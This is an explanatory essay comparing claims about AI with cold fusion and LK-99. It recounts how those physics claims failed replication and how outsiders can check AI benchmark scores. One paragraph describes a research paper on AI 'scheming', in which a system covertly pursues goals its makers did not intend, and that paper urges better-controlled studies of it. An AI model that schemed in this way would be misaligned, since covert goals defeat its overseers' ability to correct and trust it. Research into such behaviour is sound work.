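# Does measured, widely used AI differ from cold fusion and other claims that failed replication?

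## Why are claims about AI compared with cold fusion?

Cold fusion is a supposed nuclear reaction at or near room temperature. The chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced it in March 1989, after their tabletop experiments with palladium and heavy water seemed to give off more heat than chemistry could explain. Most scientists who tried to reproduce the result failed, and "cold fusion" became a byword for scientific embarrassment. Something similar happened in 2023, when a South Korean team reported that LK-99, a compound of copper, lead, phosphorus and oxygen, conducted electricity without resistance at room temperature. Within weeks, according to Scientific American, physicists who tried to confirm the report had mostly discredited it.

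Some people who doubt strong claims about artificial intelligence (AI) group them with cold fusion and other claims that failed replication. A common reply is that outsiders could never make a cold fusion cell work on demand, whereas anyone can open a chatbot and see what it does. That reply is stronger for some claims about AI than for others.

Most of the AI systems in this dispute are language models. A language model is a statistical model of text that predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) from the text so far, as *How should the advent of large language models affect the practice of science?* (2023) explains. Developers train the large ones on trillions of tokens, and these models can also translate, answer exam questions and write programs. An agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a code editor. For example, it may write a program,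 run it, read the error message and try again. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to compare AI systems. Replication means that an independent group repeats a test and gets the same result. For language models, this usually means a similar success rate, because a model may give different answers to the same question.

### The sceptic's argument

In steps, the argument runs as follows.

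1. Exciting scientific claims have often turned out to be false, even when honest and competent people made them.
2. The false ones tended to share certain marks. Their proponents announced them before other scientists had reviewed the work, money or fame hung on the outcome, and believers explained away each failure to reproduce the effect.
3. Claims about AI bear those marks.
4. So claims about AI deserve the same low starting credence as a new report of cold fusion.

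Few physicists would dispute step 1. Stone's *Pathological Science* collects results that looked statistically impressive but later proved wrong. Several come from high-energy physics, and none involved fraud. The title comes from the chemist Irving Langmuir, whose *Colloquium on Pathological Science* (1953) described a series of such episodes and their common symptoms. *Pathological Water Science* (2020) lists cold fusion among the later examples. It distinguishes this kind of failure from pseudoscience because the people involved are mostly trained scientists who use the scientific method well but are misled by what they observe.

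Langmuir's symptoms differ somewhat from the sceptic's marks. Berkeley Lab's *Pathological Science* summarises them as an effect that stays close to the limit of detection, claims of great accuracy, fantastic theories, and excuses thought up on the spot to answer criticism. The list does not include early announcement or money. The faintness of the effect is prominent in it, but AI fits that symptom poorly, because nobody needs a sensitive instrument to tell whether a program written by a model runs.

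The comparison with cold fusion fits better on excuses and money. *Against credulous AI hype*, a spring 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a full recent version of step 3. It advises reading launch documents as advertising, because each big model release represents billions of dollars already spent and perhaps billions more in new investment. It also cites an awkward result for Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.7, which did significantly worse than its predecessor on MRCR, a benchmark that tests work with long texts by adding many distractors. Anthropic replied that it had been phasing MRCR out because people do not use long texts that way. That could be called an ad hoc excuse, though Anthropic had published the bad score itself, and a commenter under the post said that long documents criticising one's own product are an unusual form of marketing.

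Some AI claims have also failed when outsiders checked them. In *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe two *Nature* papers from December 2023. The papers reported that AI had discovered more than 2.2 million new materials and that a robotic laboratory had made 41 of them. Critics found that the team had misidentified most of the 41 and that the rest were already known. A sample of 250 compounds from the larger set was mostly junk.

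Step 4 needs a reference class, the set of past cases used to judge how likely a new claim is to be true. AI looks suspect when compared with cold fusion but ordinary when compared with other software that customers pay for. One could also compare it with AI's own past, which gives a mixed answer. In a table published in Communications of the ACM in 2025, the historian Thomas Haigh described the AI of the last century as "hugely hyped" and today's as "spectacularly hyped". He also noted that the old AI rarely left the laboratory, while the new AI is widely used on the big technology platforms.

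Even a harsh reference class sets only the starting odds. Suppose a sceptic gives a claim odds of 1 to 99, and a true claim is ten times as likely as a false one to pass each test. Each pass multiplies the odds by ten, so after three passes they are 1,000 to 99, a probability of about 91%. The odds can be multiplied this way only if the tests do not share a flaw. Three benchmarks whose answers all leaked into the training data provide little more evidence than one. If nobody can devise a test, we have only the starting odds to go on.

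### The reply

Defenders of AI say that cold fusion lacked such tests. In *Risk and Scientific Reputation*, the philosopher Huw Price (2022) quotes a US government energy agency that in 2021, more than thirty years after the announcement of cold fusion, still knew of no "widely accepted, on-demand, repeatable" experiment. A language model runs on demand, so a user can give it a task that its developer has never seen, check the answer, and repeat the test the next day.

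This is a strong reply, but testing by outsiders is weaker evidence than it sounds. Price followed the case of Andrea Rossi, an Italian engineer who claimed to have a working cold fusion reactor. Swedish and Italian physicists tested one of Rossi's devices for extended periods, including a month in the second test, and reported far more heat than any chemical process could explain. Experimenters in Russia and China then reported duplicating the effect. Rossi's financial backers remained unconvinced and refused to pay an $89 million success fee. Outside testers can be wrong, especially when they depend on the inventor for the apparatus, and most people who test the leading AI models depend on the developer for access.

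Popularity is weaker evidence still. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, puts together the case for taking AI seriously in CFG's *Beyond the AI hype*, and much of that case rests on revenue and on rapid uptake by companies. Those figures show that customers expect some benefit. Homeopathy has paying customers as well. CFG is on firmer ground with direct comparisons against professionals, such as a controlled study of diagnosis from written case reports: doctors alone got 74% right, doctors with AI help 76%, and the AI alone 90%. There somebody knew the right answers and counted. (A case report is still much tidier than a patient.)

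### Three claims that the dispute runs together

A capability claim is a claim that an AI system can now do some task at a stated success rate. The reply that AI, unlike cold fusion, is measured and widely used applies well to such claims, because people test them by running the system on new tasks and scoring the output. A capability claim can be true of one task and false of a similar one, so a general verdict that "AI works" or "AI is hype" has little content.

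A growth claim is a forecast that these abilities will keep increasing, perhaps until machines match or outdo people at nearly everything. Past scores can establish a trend, but showing that it will continue requires some account of what drives it and what might stop it. *Startups and academics clash* (Barfield, 2025) reported that leaders of the big AI companies expected human-level machine intelligence soon, while many researchers considered the talk marketing spin. Someone can agree with those researchers and still use a chatbot every day without contradiction.

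A risk claim states that present or future AI systems could cause catastrophic harm. It needs the most support because its proponents must show that a system would be able to do great damage, how it would come to do so, whether by its own tendencies or at a person's direction, and why safeguards would fail. Nobody can run the catastrophe as a trial. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, add that there is no reference class from which to estimate the odds of AI causing human extinction. That objection also weakens the sceptic's step 4, since a class of failed physics discoveries is no better a guide to those odds than any other class.

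The odds people give for AI "doom" are personal judgements. When the extinction debate reached a mass audience in September 2026, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported odds of 10%, 20% and sometimes far higher. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) noted that there is no scientific way to determine these odds, and that "doom" means literal extinction to some people and the loss of human control over society to others. The wide use of chatbots doesn't help to choose between these figures.

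### Who has made comparisons of this kind

Very few writers explicitly compare AI with cold fusion or LK-99, and no school of thought holds the four-step argument, so it is better to treat it as an argument that anyone might make. Published comparisons mostly involve other scientific embarrassments, and they concern different claims.

The web developer Baldur Bjarnason (2023) made the bluntest charge, writing of "how incredibly common pseudo-science and snake oil is in AI research". Steven Salzberg, who has written against pseudoscience for more than fifteen years, is more selective. In *AI badly needs a dose of skepticism* (2026), Salzberg first praises ChatGPT for writing, in seconds, a short program that would have taken at least half an hour by hand. Salzberg then criticises a group of models trained on DNA sequences, whose developers say they can predict the effect of virtually any mutation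 in the human genome. Salzberg likens these claims to acupuncture and homeopathy because they are implausible and largely unfalsifiable. Salzberg considers them implausible because heart cells and neurons carry identical DNA but behave quite differently, so the sequence alone cannot show how a gene will act. They are largely unfalsifiable, Salzberg argues, because the genome allows billions of mutations and nobody will pay for the experiments.

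The complaint about plausibility is strong, but the one about falsifiability is overstated. Researchers can test a claim about billions of mutations on a fair sample that the developers did not choose, just as 250 compounds were enough to discredit a list of 2.2 million materials. Outsiders have not yet tested the claim Salzberg criticizes. This is a good reason to withhold belief in it, but the reason does not apply to the coding that Salzberg checked in person.

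Another comparison comes from the physicist Richard Feynman's phrase "cargo cult science", which refers to Pacific islanders who built replicas of landing strips after the Second World War, believing these would keep the supply planes coming. Edlyn Levine's 2023 essay in *ACM Queue*, *Cargo Cult AI*, uses the story to illustrate the human habit of mistaking correlation for causation. Levine argues that neural networks, the kind of program behind language models, share this weakness. A network trained on old astronomical tables could predict where the known planets will appear, but it could not explain why they move as they do, and so would never get from Kepler's laws to Newton's. Levine does not discuss failed replication, and calls the progress of AI impressive while disputing that language models are an early form of general intelligence. The essay describes the limits of 2023 models,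 and similar predictions have held up poorly. The commenter on *Against credulous AI hype* remarked that confident arguments about the fundamental limits of language models "have not had a great track record".

In *The LK-99 Superconductor Buzz* (2023), written before it was known whether LK-99 was a room-temperature superconductor, the blogger Alberto Romero compared public reactions to the material and to AI, not the evidence for them. Romero thought a room-temperature superconductor might change the world more than AI would, yet people were discussing it far more soberly. Romero called ChatGPT's ability "undeniable" but criticized the predictions people based on it. *how do you build the everything machine?* (2025) refers to hot fusion, the energy source always said to be 20 years away. Hot fusion is real physics with a long record of missed dates, so it suits doubts about forecasts much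 better than cold fusion does.

The most instructive comparisons concern the risk claim. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute, compares research on "scheming", in which an AI system covertly pursues goals its makers did not intend, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs, and researchers living with their animals noted down the most striking combinations. Then the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every exchange with another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been prompting the signs without knowing it. Everyone agreed that the apes made signs, but people had misinterpreted what the signs meant. AI research is likelier to go wrong in this way than in the way cold fusion did, where the effect itself did not turn up. Summerfield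 and colleagues ask for control conditions and fewer anecdotes, and state explicitly that they are not dismissing the risk. They also accept the capability claim in passing, writing that the first non-human agent to master natural language was an AI system.

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen does dismiss the risk. *Why They Disagree* (2025) reconstructs his reasoning: claims without testable hypotheses are closer to religion than to science, extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof, and the claim that AI will destroy humanity is extraordinary. His argument is the closest of these comparisons to the sceptic's step 4.

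Price uses cold fusion to draw the opposite lesson. Price helped found a Cambridge centre for the study of existential risk. At a workshop it held in 2017, researchers on AI risk and researchers on cold fusion both described working in a disreputable field. In Price's view, a bad reputation can trap a subject because scientists who look at the evidence risk their own standing, and this is dangerous when wrongly dismissing the subject would have serious consequences. Price proposes a "High stakes/low bar" rule, under which the worse a possible outcome is, the less probable it needs to be to deserve attention. For cold fusion, Price set the bar at 5%. Price had also bet that two developers, including Rossi, would prove to have genuine cold fusion, but lost in 2019 when three physicists judged that neither had shown evidence putting the probability above 50%.

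The rule concerns what to investigate rather than what to believe, so losing the bets does not refute it. A sceptic could think an AI catastrophe unlikely and still accept that people should study it. The rule is easiest to accept when a false alarm costs only some research money, as Price argued was true of cold fusion. It is much less helpful for deciding on drastic precautions, such as halting AI development, where a false alarm would cause large losses.

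## How did cold fusion and the room-temperature superconductors fail?

Belief in cold fusion faded over several months of contradictory experiments. Nobody found one mistake that accounts for all the positive results, and a small group of scientists still works on the subject. The claim that LK-99 was a room-temperature superconductor lasted only about four weeks, because chemists identified the impurity behind its most striking measurement.

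### The cell and the claim

Fleischmann and Pons used a glass jar of heavy water, in which the hydrogen is deuterium, a form with a neutron as well as the usual proton in its nucleus. They put a thin palladium rod in the jar with platinum wire around it, and dissolved a lithium compound in the water to make it conduct. An electric current split the heavy water into oxygen, which bubbled off at the platinum, and deuterium, some of which soaked into the palladium. Palladium can absorb seven or eight deuterium atoms for every ten of its own, and they hoped this crowding would push some deuterium nuclei close enough together to fuse.

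David Goodstein (1994), in *Whatever Happened to Cold Fusion?*, recalls that the two chemists feared being scooped by Steven Jones, a physicist at nearby Brigham Young University who was about to report neutrons from similar experiments. They announced their result at a University of Utah press conference on 23 March 1989, before publishing a paper. Physics Today's *Doubts Grow as Many Attempts at Cold Fusion Fail* (1989) reports that they claimed to produce heat at four times the rate of the input power. Their paper, published on 10 April, made a smaller claim. The Energy Research Advisory Board's *Cold Fusion Research* (1989), an expert review for the US Department of Energy, lists the paper's results as excess heat of 5% to 111% in nine cells, with no control experiments.

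Excess heat is the result of a subtraction. Calorimetry, the measurement of heat, tells the experimenter how much warmth leaves the cell. Some of the electrical power never becomes heat, because it goes into splitting the water and leaves with the gas. For heavy water this part equals 1.53 volts times the current. In an open cell, where the gas escapes, the sum is therefore:

excess power = measured heat + (1.53 V × current) − electrical power in

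A cell that runs at 4 volts and 1 ampere draws 4 watts, of which 1.53 should leave with the gas, so the experimenter expects 2.47 watts of heat. If a third of the gas recombines into heavy water inside the cell, it releases another 0.51 watts of heat. The formula then gives excess heat equal to 13% of the input, even though no nuclear reaction has occurred.

Albagli, Ballinger and colleagues at MIT (1989) reanalyzed the Utah figures in *Measurement and Analysis of Neutron and Gamma Ray Emission Rates*. They found that in seven of the nine cases, the claimed excess was smaller than the power that complete recombination of the gas would have returned. This doesn't prove that the gas recombined, but it shows that ordinary chemistry could explain the excess in those cases, although Fleischmann and Pons had called any non-nuclear source inconceivable. One way to remove this uncertainty is to use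 a closed cell, in which a catalyst recombines all the gas. The panel found that most experimenters who used closed cells saw no excess heat.

### The missing neutrons

Physicists couldn't tell from heat alone whether fusion had produced it, so they looked for fusion's products. When two deuterium nuclei fuse, they briefly form a helium nucleus with too much energy to hold together. About half the time it emits a neutron, and the other half it emits a proton and leaves tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen. The first outcome releases 3.27 million electronvolts (MeV) and the second 4.03 MeV, for an average of 3.65 MeV per fusion, or about 5.8 × 10⁻¹³ joules.

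One watt of fusion heat needs about 1.7 trillion reactions a second, and about half of them should each emit a neutron. For one size of rod, Fleischmann and Pons reported 1.4 watts of excess power and 32,000 neutrons a second from each cubic centimetre of palladium. That much heat should have produced about 1.2 trillion neutrons a second, some 37 million times as many as they reported. The panel put the general shortfall at a factor of a billion. "If it were true, they'd both be dead," a colleague who was a veteran of nuclear experiments told Goodstein on the evening of the press conference.

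Even the 32,000 neutrons were doubtful. The Utah team's published evidence for neutrons was a gamma-ray peak at 2.22 MeV, the energy released when hydrogen in the surrounding water captures a neutron. Albagli and colleagues at MIT pointed out that the peak was narrower than the Utah detector could have produced, and that it lacked a feature that always accompanies a real peak at that energy. Fleischmann and Pons then moved the peak to about 2.5 MeV, but could name no process that would produce a peak there. From the rest of the Utah data, the MIT team calculated that a cell said to be giving off at least 1.7 watts had emitted at most 400 neutrons a second, less than one three-billionth of what fusion at that power would produce.

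Even if every fusion reaction in the metal made tritium and none made a neutron directly, the tritium nuclei would fly off at high speed and strike deuterium in the rod or the liquid. The panel estimated that these collisions would release about 100 million neutrons a second for each watt. Fleischmann suggested a rare reaction instead, which leaves the helium nucleus whole and normally emits a gamma ray of almost 24 MeV. One watt would have produced about 260 billion of these gamma rays a second, and the MIT detectors could have picked up as few as ten. So the metal would have to cause fusion, favour an outcome that is ordinarily about ten million times rarer than the others, and absorb the radiation.

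There was also a theoretical objection to fusion in the cell. Deuterium nuclei repel each other, and in palladium they are more than twice as far apart as in a molecule of deuterium gas, which does not noticeably fuse. The panel calculated that a mass of the gas equal to the Sun's would produce one fusion a year. The reported effects needed a rate 40 to 50 powers of ten higher. Theories have been wrong before, so this objection could not settle the matter by itself. The neutron shortfall is harder to dismiss because the claimants themselves reported too few neutrons for the heat they claimed.

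### What other laboratories found

Scientists began building cells within hours of the cold fusion announcement, mostly without proper instructions. Goodwin (1989), in *Fusion in a Flask*, describes researchers working out the size of the cell from newspaper photographs. A Caltech group guessed one of the ingredients wrong, and an MIT team of nearly 40 people started each day by going over the rumours.

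The first stage of the MIT work used a crude apparatus that could detect about 0.3 watts, while the Utah figures implied at least 1.1. The second stage compared two matched cells, one with heavy water and one with ordinary water. An automatically controlled heater held each cell at about 46 °C, so any unexplained source of heat would have reduced the heater's power. After about 200 hours, Albagli and colleagues saw no difference between the cells. This setup could detect 40 milliwatts and the Utah claim implied 79, which is a thin margin, especially as they had to subtract a drift caused by the slow loss of liquid. Supporters of cold fusion have contested this and other negative tests ever since, in papers that New Energy Times' *Analysis of 1989 Experiments That Allegedly Disproved "Cold Fusion"* collects. The radiation test had a much wider margin. Neutrons at the claimed rate would have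 driven one counter to 650 times its background, but it stayed at background.

Caltech says its effort began as a lark by a couple of postdocs and grew to some 20 people. They tried rods with various metallurgical treatments in different electrolytes, and *Searches for low-temperature nuclear fusion of deuterium in palladium* (1989) reports no sign of excess heat, neutrons, gamma rays, tritium or helium. The heat tests covered only five cells, according to the panel's table. Harwell, the British atomic energy laboratory, ran 11 cells with palladium rods, beads, ribbons and castings for up to 33 days, alongside 14 control cells. Fleischmann was a consultant to Harwell and had briefed its scientists, so they knew more about the original cells than most. They also found nothing, and a minister told the UK Parliament that the work had ended for that reason.

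Meanwhile, several confirmations failed. On 11 April a group at Texas A&M University announced excess energy of 20% to 80%, then retracted the result in June, when members of the panel visited. Other groups withdrew or toned down reports of neutrons after finding that their counters responded to humidity or vibration. At Frascati, near Rome, Francesco Scaramuzzi had cooled and warmed titanium shavings in deuterium gas and recorded bursts of neutrons. By the time of the panel's report, nobody at Frascati had been able to confirm the bursts.

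Jones's claim was much smaller from the start. He reported no heat, only about a tenth of a neutron per second, which would have mattered to physics but not to the energy supply. *Upper limits on neutron and γ-ray emission from cold fusion* (1989) put the rate at least 50 times lower than he had reported. Jones kept looking with better detectors, and he and his colleagues eventually reported a null result in *Search for Neutron, Gamma and X-Ray Emissions from Pd/LiOD Electrolytic Cells*.

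Goodstein writes that the cold fusion affair effectively ended on 1 May 1989, when Nathan Lewis presented Caltech's negative experiments and Steven Koonin presented the theoretical case against the effect at an American Physical Society session in Baltimore. Goodstein acknowledges being a friend of both. His date slightly oversimplifies the ending, because groups at Texas A&M and Stanford were still reporting excess heat later that month.

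The Department of Energy's panel spent the summer visiting laboratories. By November it had papers, published or submitted, from five groups that saw excess heat and 13 that did not. Unpublished reports split 11 to 13, so a simple count would have settled little. Three other observations were stronger evidence against excess heat. Groups that saw it could not always reproduce it under seemingly identical conditions. When they supplied their cells or materials to other laboratories, the effect usually did not appear. And panel members found no cell that was said to be producing excess heat at the time of their visits.

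The panel judged the evidence for a new nuclear process "not persuasive" and advised against any special funding, but was sympathetic to modest support for careful experiments. It could not explain some reported bursts of heat, which were too large to attribute to poor calibration alone. In a preamble written largely by the physicist Norman Ramsey, the panel conceded that nobody could yet declare every claim proved or disproved, because supporters could dismiss any failed experiment as not having worked for unknown reasons.

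### Is the case closed?

In *Gatekeeping* (2026), Messinger, Metzler and Price make the fullest recent argument that science dismissed cold fusion too quickly. Price is the philosopher who lost the bets on cold fusion developers. All three think there is likely something new in the subject.

Their best argument is that most of the 1989 tests were new experiments loosely modelled on the original, rather than replications of it. To repeat an experiment, a laboratory needs the full procedure and the same materials, and Fleischmann and Pons had published neither the exact preparation of the palladium nor the details of how they loaded it. Messinger and colleagues know of only one exact repetition, by a French team under Lonchampt in 1996, which reported excess heat of 0% to 5% below 70 °C, about 10% between 70 °C and boiling point, and up to 150% at boiling.

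A related complaint, that there were too few negative tests, is much weaker when the tests are counted together. Fleischmann and Pons are said to have told a colleague in 1989 that only 10% to 20% of their rods gave heat, while MIT's best-known comparison used a single heavy-water rod. If one rod in ten works, a test of one rod will fail nine times out of ten. But six of the negative groups in the panel's table ran a total of about 50 cells. If each cell had a one-in-ten chance of working, all 50 would fail only about once in 200 tries.

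This calculation assumes that the cells had a fair chance of producing excess heat, which supporters deny. In 1993 American and Japanese groups reported that excess heat appeared only when the palladium held at least 85 deuterium atoms for every 100 palladium atoms. The MIT team measured about 75 per 100 in its main experiment and less in some earlier rods. If the threshold is real, those rods could not have produced excess heat, however many of them MIT tested. This is a serious objection to the negative heat tests, but it doesn't explain the lack of neutrons, since the Utah cells were supposed to be producing heat already. Physicists at the University of Utah placed detectors in Pons's own laboratory for 67 hours while several cells were running, and found no neutrons above background.

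Some supporters have since reported that helium increased with excess heat, in about the quantity that a radiation-free version of the rare helium-producing reaction would give. That would be the right sort of evidence, because it ties the heat to a nuclear product. But helium from the air is easily mistaken for a reaction product, since air contains about five parts per million of it. In the 1920s two German chemists reported that palladium had turned hydrogen into helium, and later admitted that their helium had come from the air.

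Google funded a new search for cold fusion from 2015, with about a dozen projects and some 30 researchers. The team reported in *Nature* in 2019 that the work had "yet to yield any evidence of such an effect". It also conceded that the 1989 debunking was "perhaps premature", because nobody had credibly reached the conditions in which the effect was supposed to occur. Messinger and colleagues complain that this team, too, called its experiments replications without having the original recipes. The complaint is fair, but if a well-funded team still can't obtain a working recipe after 30 years, the supporters have very little that anyone could test.

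Much of the remaining evidence in *Gatekeeping* concerns who has taken an interest in cold fusion. In a second Department of Energy review in 2004, a third of the 18 reviewers found the evidence for nuclear reactions at least somewhat convincing. The physicist Robert Duncan visited an Israeli laboratory for the television programme *60 Minutes* in 2009, expecting to find nothing, and left believing that the excess heat was real. The European Union has made two grants totalling nearly €10 million, and a US agency has put about $10 million into eight projects. Grants show that officials think cold fusion is worth investigating, but they provide little evidence about whether it is real.

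The three disclose that they have a stake in the outcome. Messinger and Metzler belong to an MIT team in the US programme and have received support from the Anthropocene Institute, and the three call their paper a "partial" history in both senses of the word. They are right that 1989 was a poor example of how to check a claim, and that a mistaken dismissal would have meant losing a source of cheap energy. Neither point makes the effect more likely to exist. Small oddities in how deuterium behaves inside metals may well be real, but in the 37 years since the 1989 claim of watts of fusion heat from a jar, nobody has produced a cell that works for independent researchers.

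### LK-99 and the retracted papers

A superconductor carries current without resistance and expels magnetic fields. Every confirmed one needs either very low temperatures or enormous pressure. In July 2023 a team led by Sukbae Lee and Ji-Hoon Kim, of the Quantum Energy Research Centre in Seoul, claimed in two preprints (papers not yet peer-reviewed) that a material called LK-99 was a superconductor at ordinary pressure and at temperatures up to about 127 °C.

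The team reported that the resistance of a sample fell sharply as it cooled through about 105 °C, and showed a video of a small flake tilting up over a magnet with one edge still touching it. The preprints gave a recipe that needed only common chemicals and a furnace, so others could try it at once. By the end of July, groups in India and China had made the material and found no superconductivity.

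Other researchers also saw the drop in resistance, but an impurity explained it. The LK-99 recipe leaves behind copper and sulfur, which combine into copper sulfide. The Korean team had noted this impurity in its own samples. Prashant Jain, a chemist at the University of Illinois, recognised the temperature of the drop, about 104 °C, as the one at which copper sulfide changes its crystal structure and its resistance falls steeply. Physicists at the Chinese Academy of Sciences then measured pure copper sulfide and LK-99 that contained it. Resistance dropped sharply in both but did not reach zero in either.

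The half-floating flake had an equally ordinary explanation. Researchers at Peking University found that some of their samples had weak ferromagnetism, the kind of magnetism iron has, and that this was enough to tip an irregular flake onto its edge. In the most direct test, a team at the Max Planck Institute for Solid State Research in Stuttgart grew LK-99 crystals free of copper sulfide and found that they were insulators, with a resistance of millions of ohms. In December 2023 a verification committee of the Korean Society of Superconductivity and Cryogenics concluded that there was no evidence that LK-99 was a room-temperature superconductor.

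Peer review might not have stopped the LK-99 claim. *Nature* published and later retracted two papers by Ranga Dias of the University of Rochester and colleagues that reported superconductivity near room temperature. The first, from 2020, described a compound of hydrogen, sulfur and carbon under more than two million atmospheres of pressure. The journal retracted it in 2022 over the way the team had processed its magnetic data. The second, from March 2023, described a lutetium compound at a far lower pressure. *Nature* retracted it eight months later, after eight of its 11 authors asked it to. An investigation commissioned by the university later found that Dias had committed research misconduct, which he had denied. Outsiders had struggled to check the first claim because few laboratories can reach such pressures and Dias's group did not share its samples freely. The LK-99 preprints had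 not been peer reviewed, but they included a recipe, and outsiders settled that claim far faster.

### A surprising claim that held up

Real discoveries can be surprising too, so surprise alone does not set these failures apart. Goodstein notes that in 1986 physicists thought they knew that superconductivity could not exist above about 35 kelvins. (Kelvins count up from absolute zero, and room temperature is about 300.) That year Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller, at IBM's laboratory in Zurich, reported that a ceramic made of lanthanum, barium, copper and oxygen began to lose its resistance at around 30 kelvins. Ceramics are usually insulators, so this was an odd material to test. Bednorz and Müller were cautious and described the superconductivity only as "possible" in their paper's title.

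Groups in Tokyo and Houston had confirmed the result by the end of the year. Early in 1987, Paul Chu's group in Houston, working with colleagues in Alabama, replaced the lanthanum with yttrium and reached 93 kelvins. This made checking much easier because the material could now be cooled with liquid nitrogen, which is cheap and boils at 77 kelvins. Laboratories around the world made the new ceramic within weeks, and pupils at a high school in Gilroy, California, made it the same year. In March 1987, some 2,000 physicists crowded into an American Physical Society session in New York that ran until after three in the morning, two years before the society's Baltimore session on cold fusion.

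No one had a theory that explained these materials, and physicists still haven't agreed on one. They accepted the discovery anyway, because anyone with the ceramic and some liquid nitrogen could watch a magnet float above it. Chu's experience with a real discovery did not stop him from taking a doubtful one seriously. In October 1989 he co-chaired a workshop on cold fusion, and he and his co-chair said that error could not explain the effects.

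### What separated the failures from the success

Four features distinguish the copper oxides from the other two cases.

| Feature | Copper oxides | Cold fusion | LK-99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the effect against the noise | Resistance fell to zero and magnets floated | Heat was often smaller than an uncertain correction, and neutrons were close to background | The drop in resistance was large, but independent tests did not find zero resistance |
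| Production on demand by strangers | Yes, within months | No | Yes for the drop, but only in impure samples |
| An identified confounder (another cause that produces the same reading) | None | Several, but none that covers every case | Copper sulfide for the drop, ordinary magnetism for the tilt |
| Trend as measurement improved | The working temperature tripled | The effect mostly shrank | The effect vanished in pure crystals |

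LK-99 is the most instructive case because other researchers did reproduce its easily visible drop in resistance, so it passed much of the test that cold fusion failed. But the drop was caused by copper sulfide in the samples. Independent replication can show that an effect is real without establishing its cause, so researchers still have to check what else could produce the same result. For an AI system that scores well on an exam, one such cause would be that its training data included the answers.

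The confounder also explains why the two failures ended differently. With LK-99, researchers could remove the copper sulfide and see the effect disappear, or measure copper sulfide alone and see the same drop, which left little to argue about. Critics of cold fusion had a list of possible errors, and the panel found some of them in every positive experiment that it could study in detail. But that was weaker evidence than a demonstration, and supporters could still say that their own cells were the exception.

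When no single test is decisive, the trend across tests is useful because a real effect should stand out more clearly as instruments improve. In *Anomalous Calorimetric Results During Long-Term Evolution of Deuterium on Palladium*, Appleby, Kim and colleagues (1990) believed they had convincing evidence of excess heat, but at a relatively low level compared with earlier work. Lonchampt's team later measured as much as 150% at boiling, which supporters can cite in reply, but calorimetry is hardest at boiling because the result depends on how much of the liquid left as steam and how much as droplets, which carry away far less heat. In the copper oxides, by contrast, the effect became easier to measure as it grew.

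## Can outsiders repeat what AI companies report?

Other researchers could test LK-99 within days because the Korean team had published instructions for making it. The companies with the strongest AI models keep their training methods secret, but they sell access to the models, whereas Fleischmann and Pons never had a working product to offer. Outsiders can therefore repeat some of what an AI company reports in minutes but cannot repeat the rest at all. They may want to repeat a single answer, a test score, the training of a model with similar abilities, or a finding made inside the company.

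### Answers and scores

Someone who asks an AI model the same question twice may not get the same answer. The software usually picks each token at random, using probabilities the model has calculated. Some services let users turn off this randomness and always take the most likely token, but the answers can still differ. In 2025 Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, asked a model about Richard Feynman 1,000 times with the randomness turned off and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as Queens, New York, and eight as New York City. The answers differed because the server handled requests in batches of varying size, which changed the rounding in its arithmetic. After rewriting some of the code, the team got 1,000 identical answers.

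They could do this because the model was open-weight, meaning anyone can download its trained parameters (the weights) and run it on their own machines. ChatGPT runs on OpenAI's servers, and customers can't rewrite the code there.

Most capability claims state a success rate, so a single answer matters little. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of getting each of 200 questions right. Its score will vary from run to run with a standard deviation of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 200), or about 3.5 percentage points. (The variation is smaller if the model always gets some questions right and always fails others.) If a company reports 60% and an outsider gets 55%, this variation could explain the difference, but a score of 40% would need another explanation.

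To repeat a company's test fairly, an outsider needs the same model, questions, instructions, tools and number of attempts. Developers sometimes change a model without changing its name. Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou found that GPT-4 correctly identified numbers as prime or composite 84% of the time in March 2023 but only 51% in June. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that the model had probably been guessing on both dates and that only its usual guess had changed. Developers also offer dated versions that they promise not to alter, and outsiders can repeat tests on these until the developer withdraws them. In March 2023 OpenAI gave users three days' notice that it was shutting down Codex, a model that about 100 research papers had used. After researchers protested, OpenAI kept access open for them.

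Outsiders can run an ordinary test cheaply. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI put its model Kimi K3.1 Pro online in October 2026, and Willison tried it the same day by having it draw a pelican riding a bicycle (*Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026). Moonshot charged $10 per million tokens of output, so a 200-question test with 20,000 tokens of working per answer costs about $40. Tests in which an agent works for hours cost far more.

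Moonshot's own figures put the model roughly level with the best American ones. Moonshot had not yet released the weights, but the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had already measured the model. Willison reported that it scored 55 on the firm's index, against 58 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 53 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Maier (2026) therefore overstated the problem in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* by warning that nobody outside the company could check its numbers until it released the weights. Still, while a model runs only on its developer's servers, testers have to trust that the developer is giving them the same model as everyone else.

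### Building a similar model

No outsider can repeat the training of a leading closed model. The company doesn't disclose the data or the full method, and the computing would cost more than any university could pay.

In physics, a claim becomes most credible when another group makes its own sample and sees the same effect, as groups in Tokyo and Houston did with the copper oxides. Something close to this has happened in AI. In September 2024 OpenAI reported that a model called o1 did much better at mathematics and programming after it learned to reason at length through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. OpenAI withheld the details. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model with similar abilities, along with its weights and a description of the method. Within days Jiayi Pan, a graduate student at Berkeley, and colleagues reproduced the core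 effect in a small model that solved number puzzles, using about $30 of computing.

The second group may not be independent, because a developer can train its model on the answers of a rival's model, a practice called distillation. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence DeepSeek had done this. Success achieved this way is weaker evidence that the developer found the method independently. It is still good evidence of what the new model can do, because anyone can download the model and try it.

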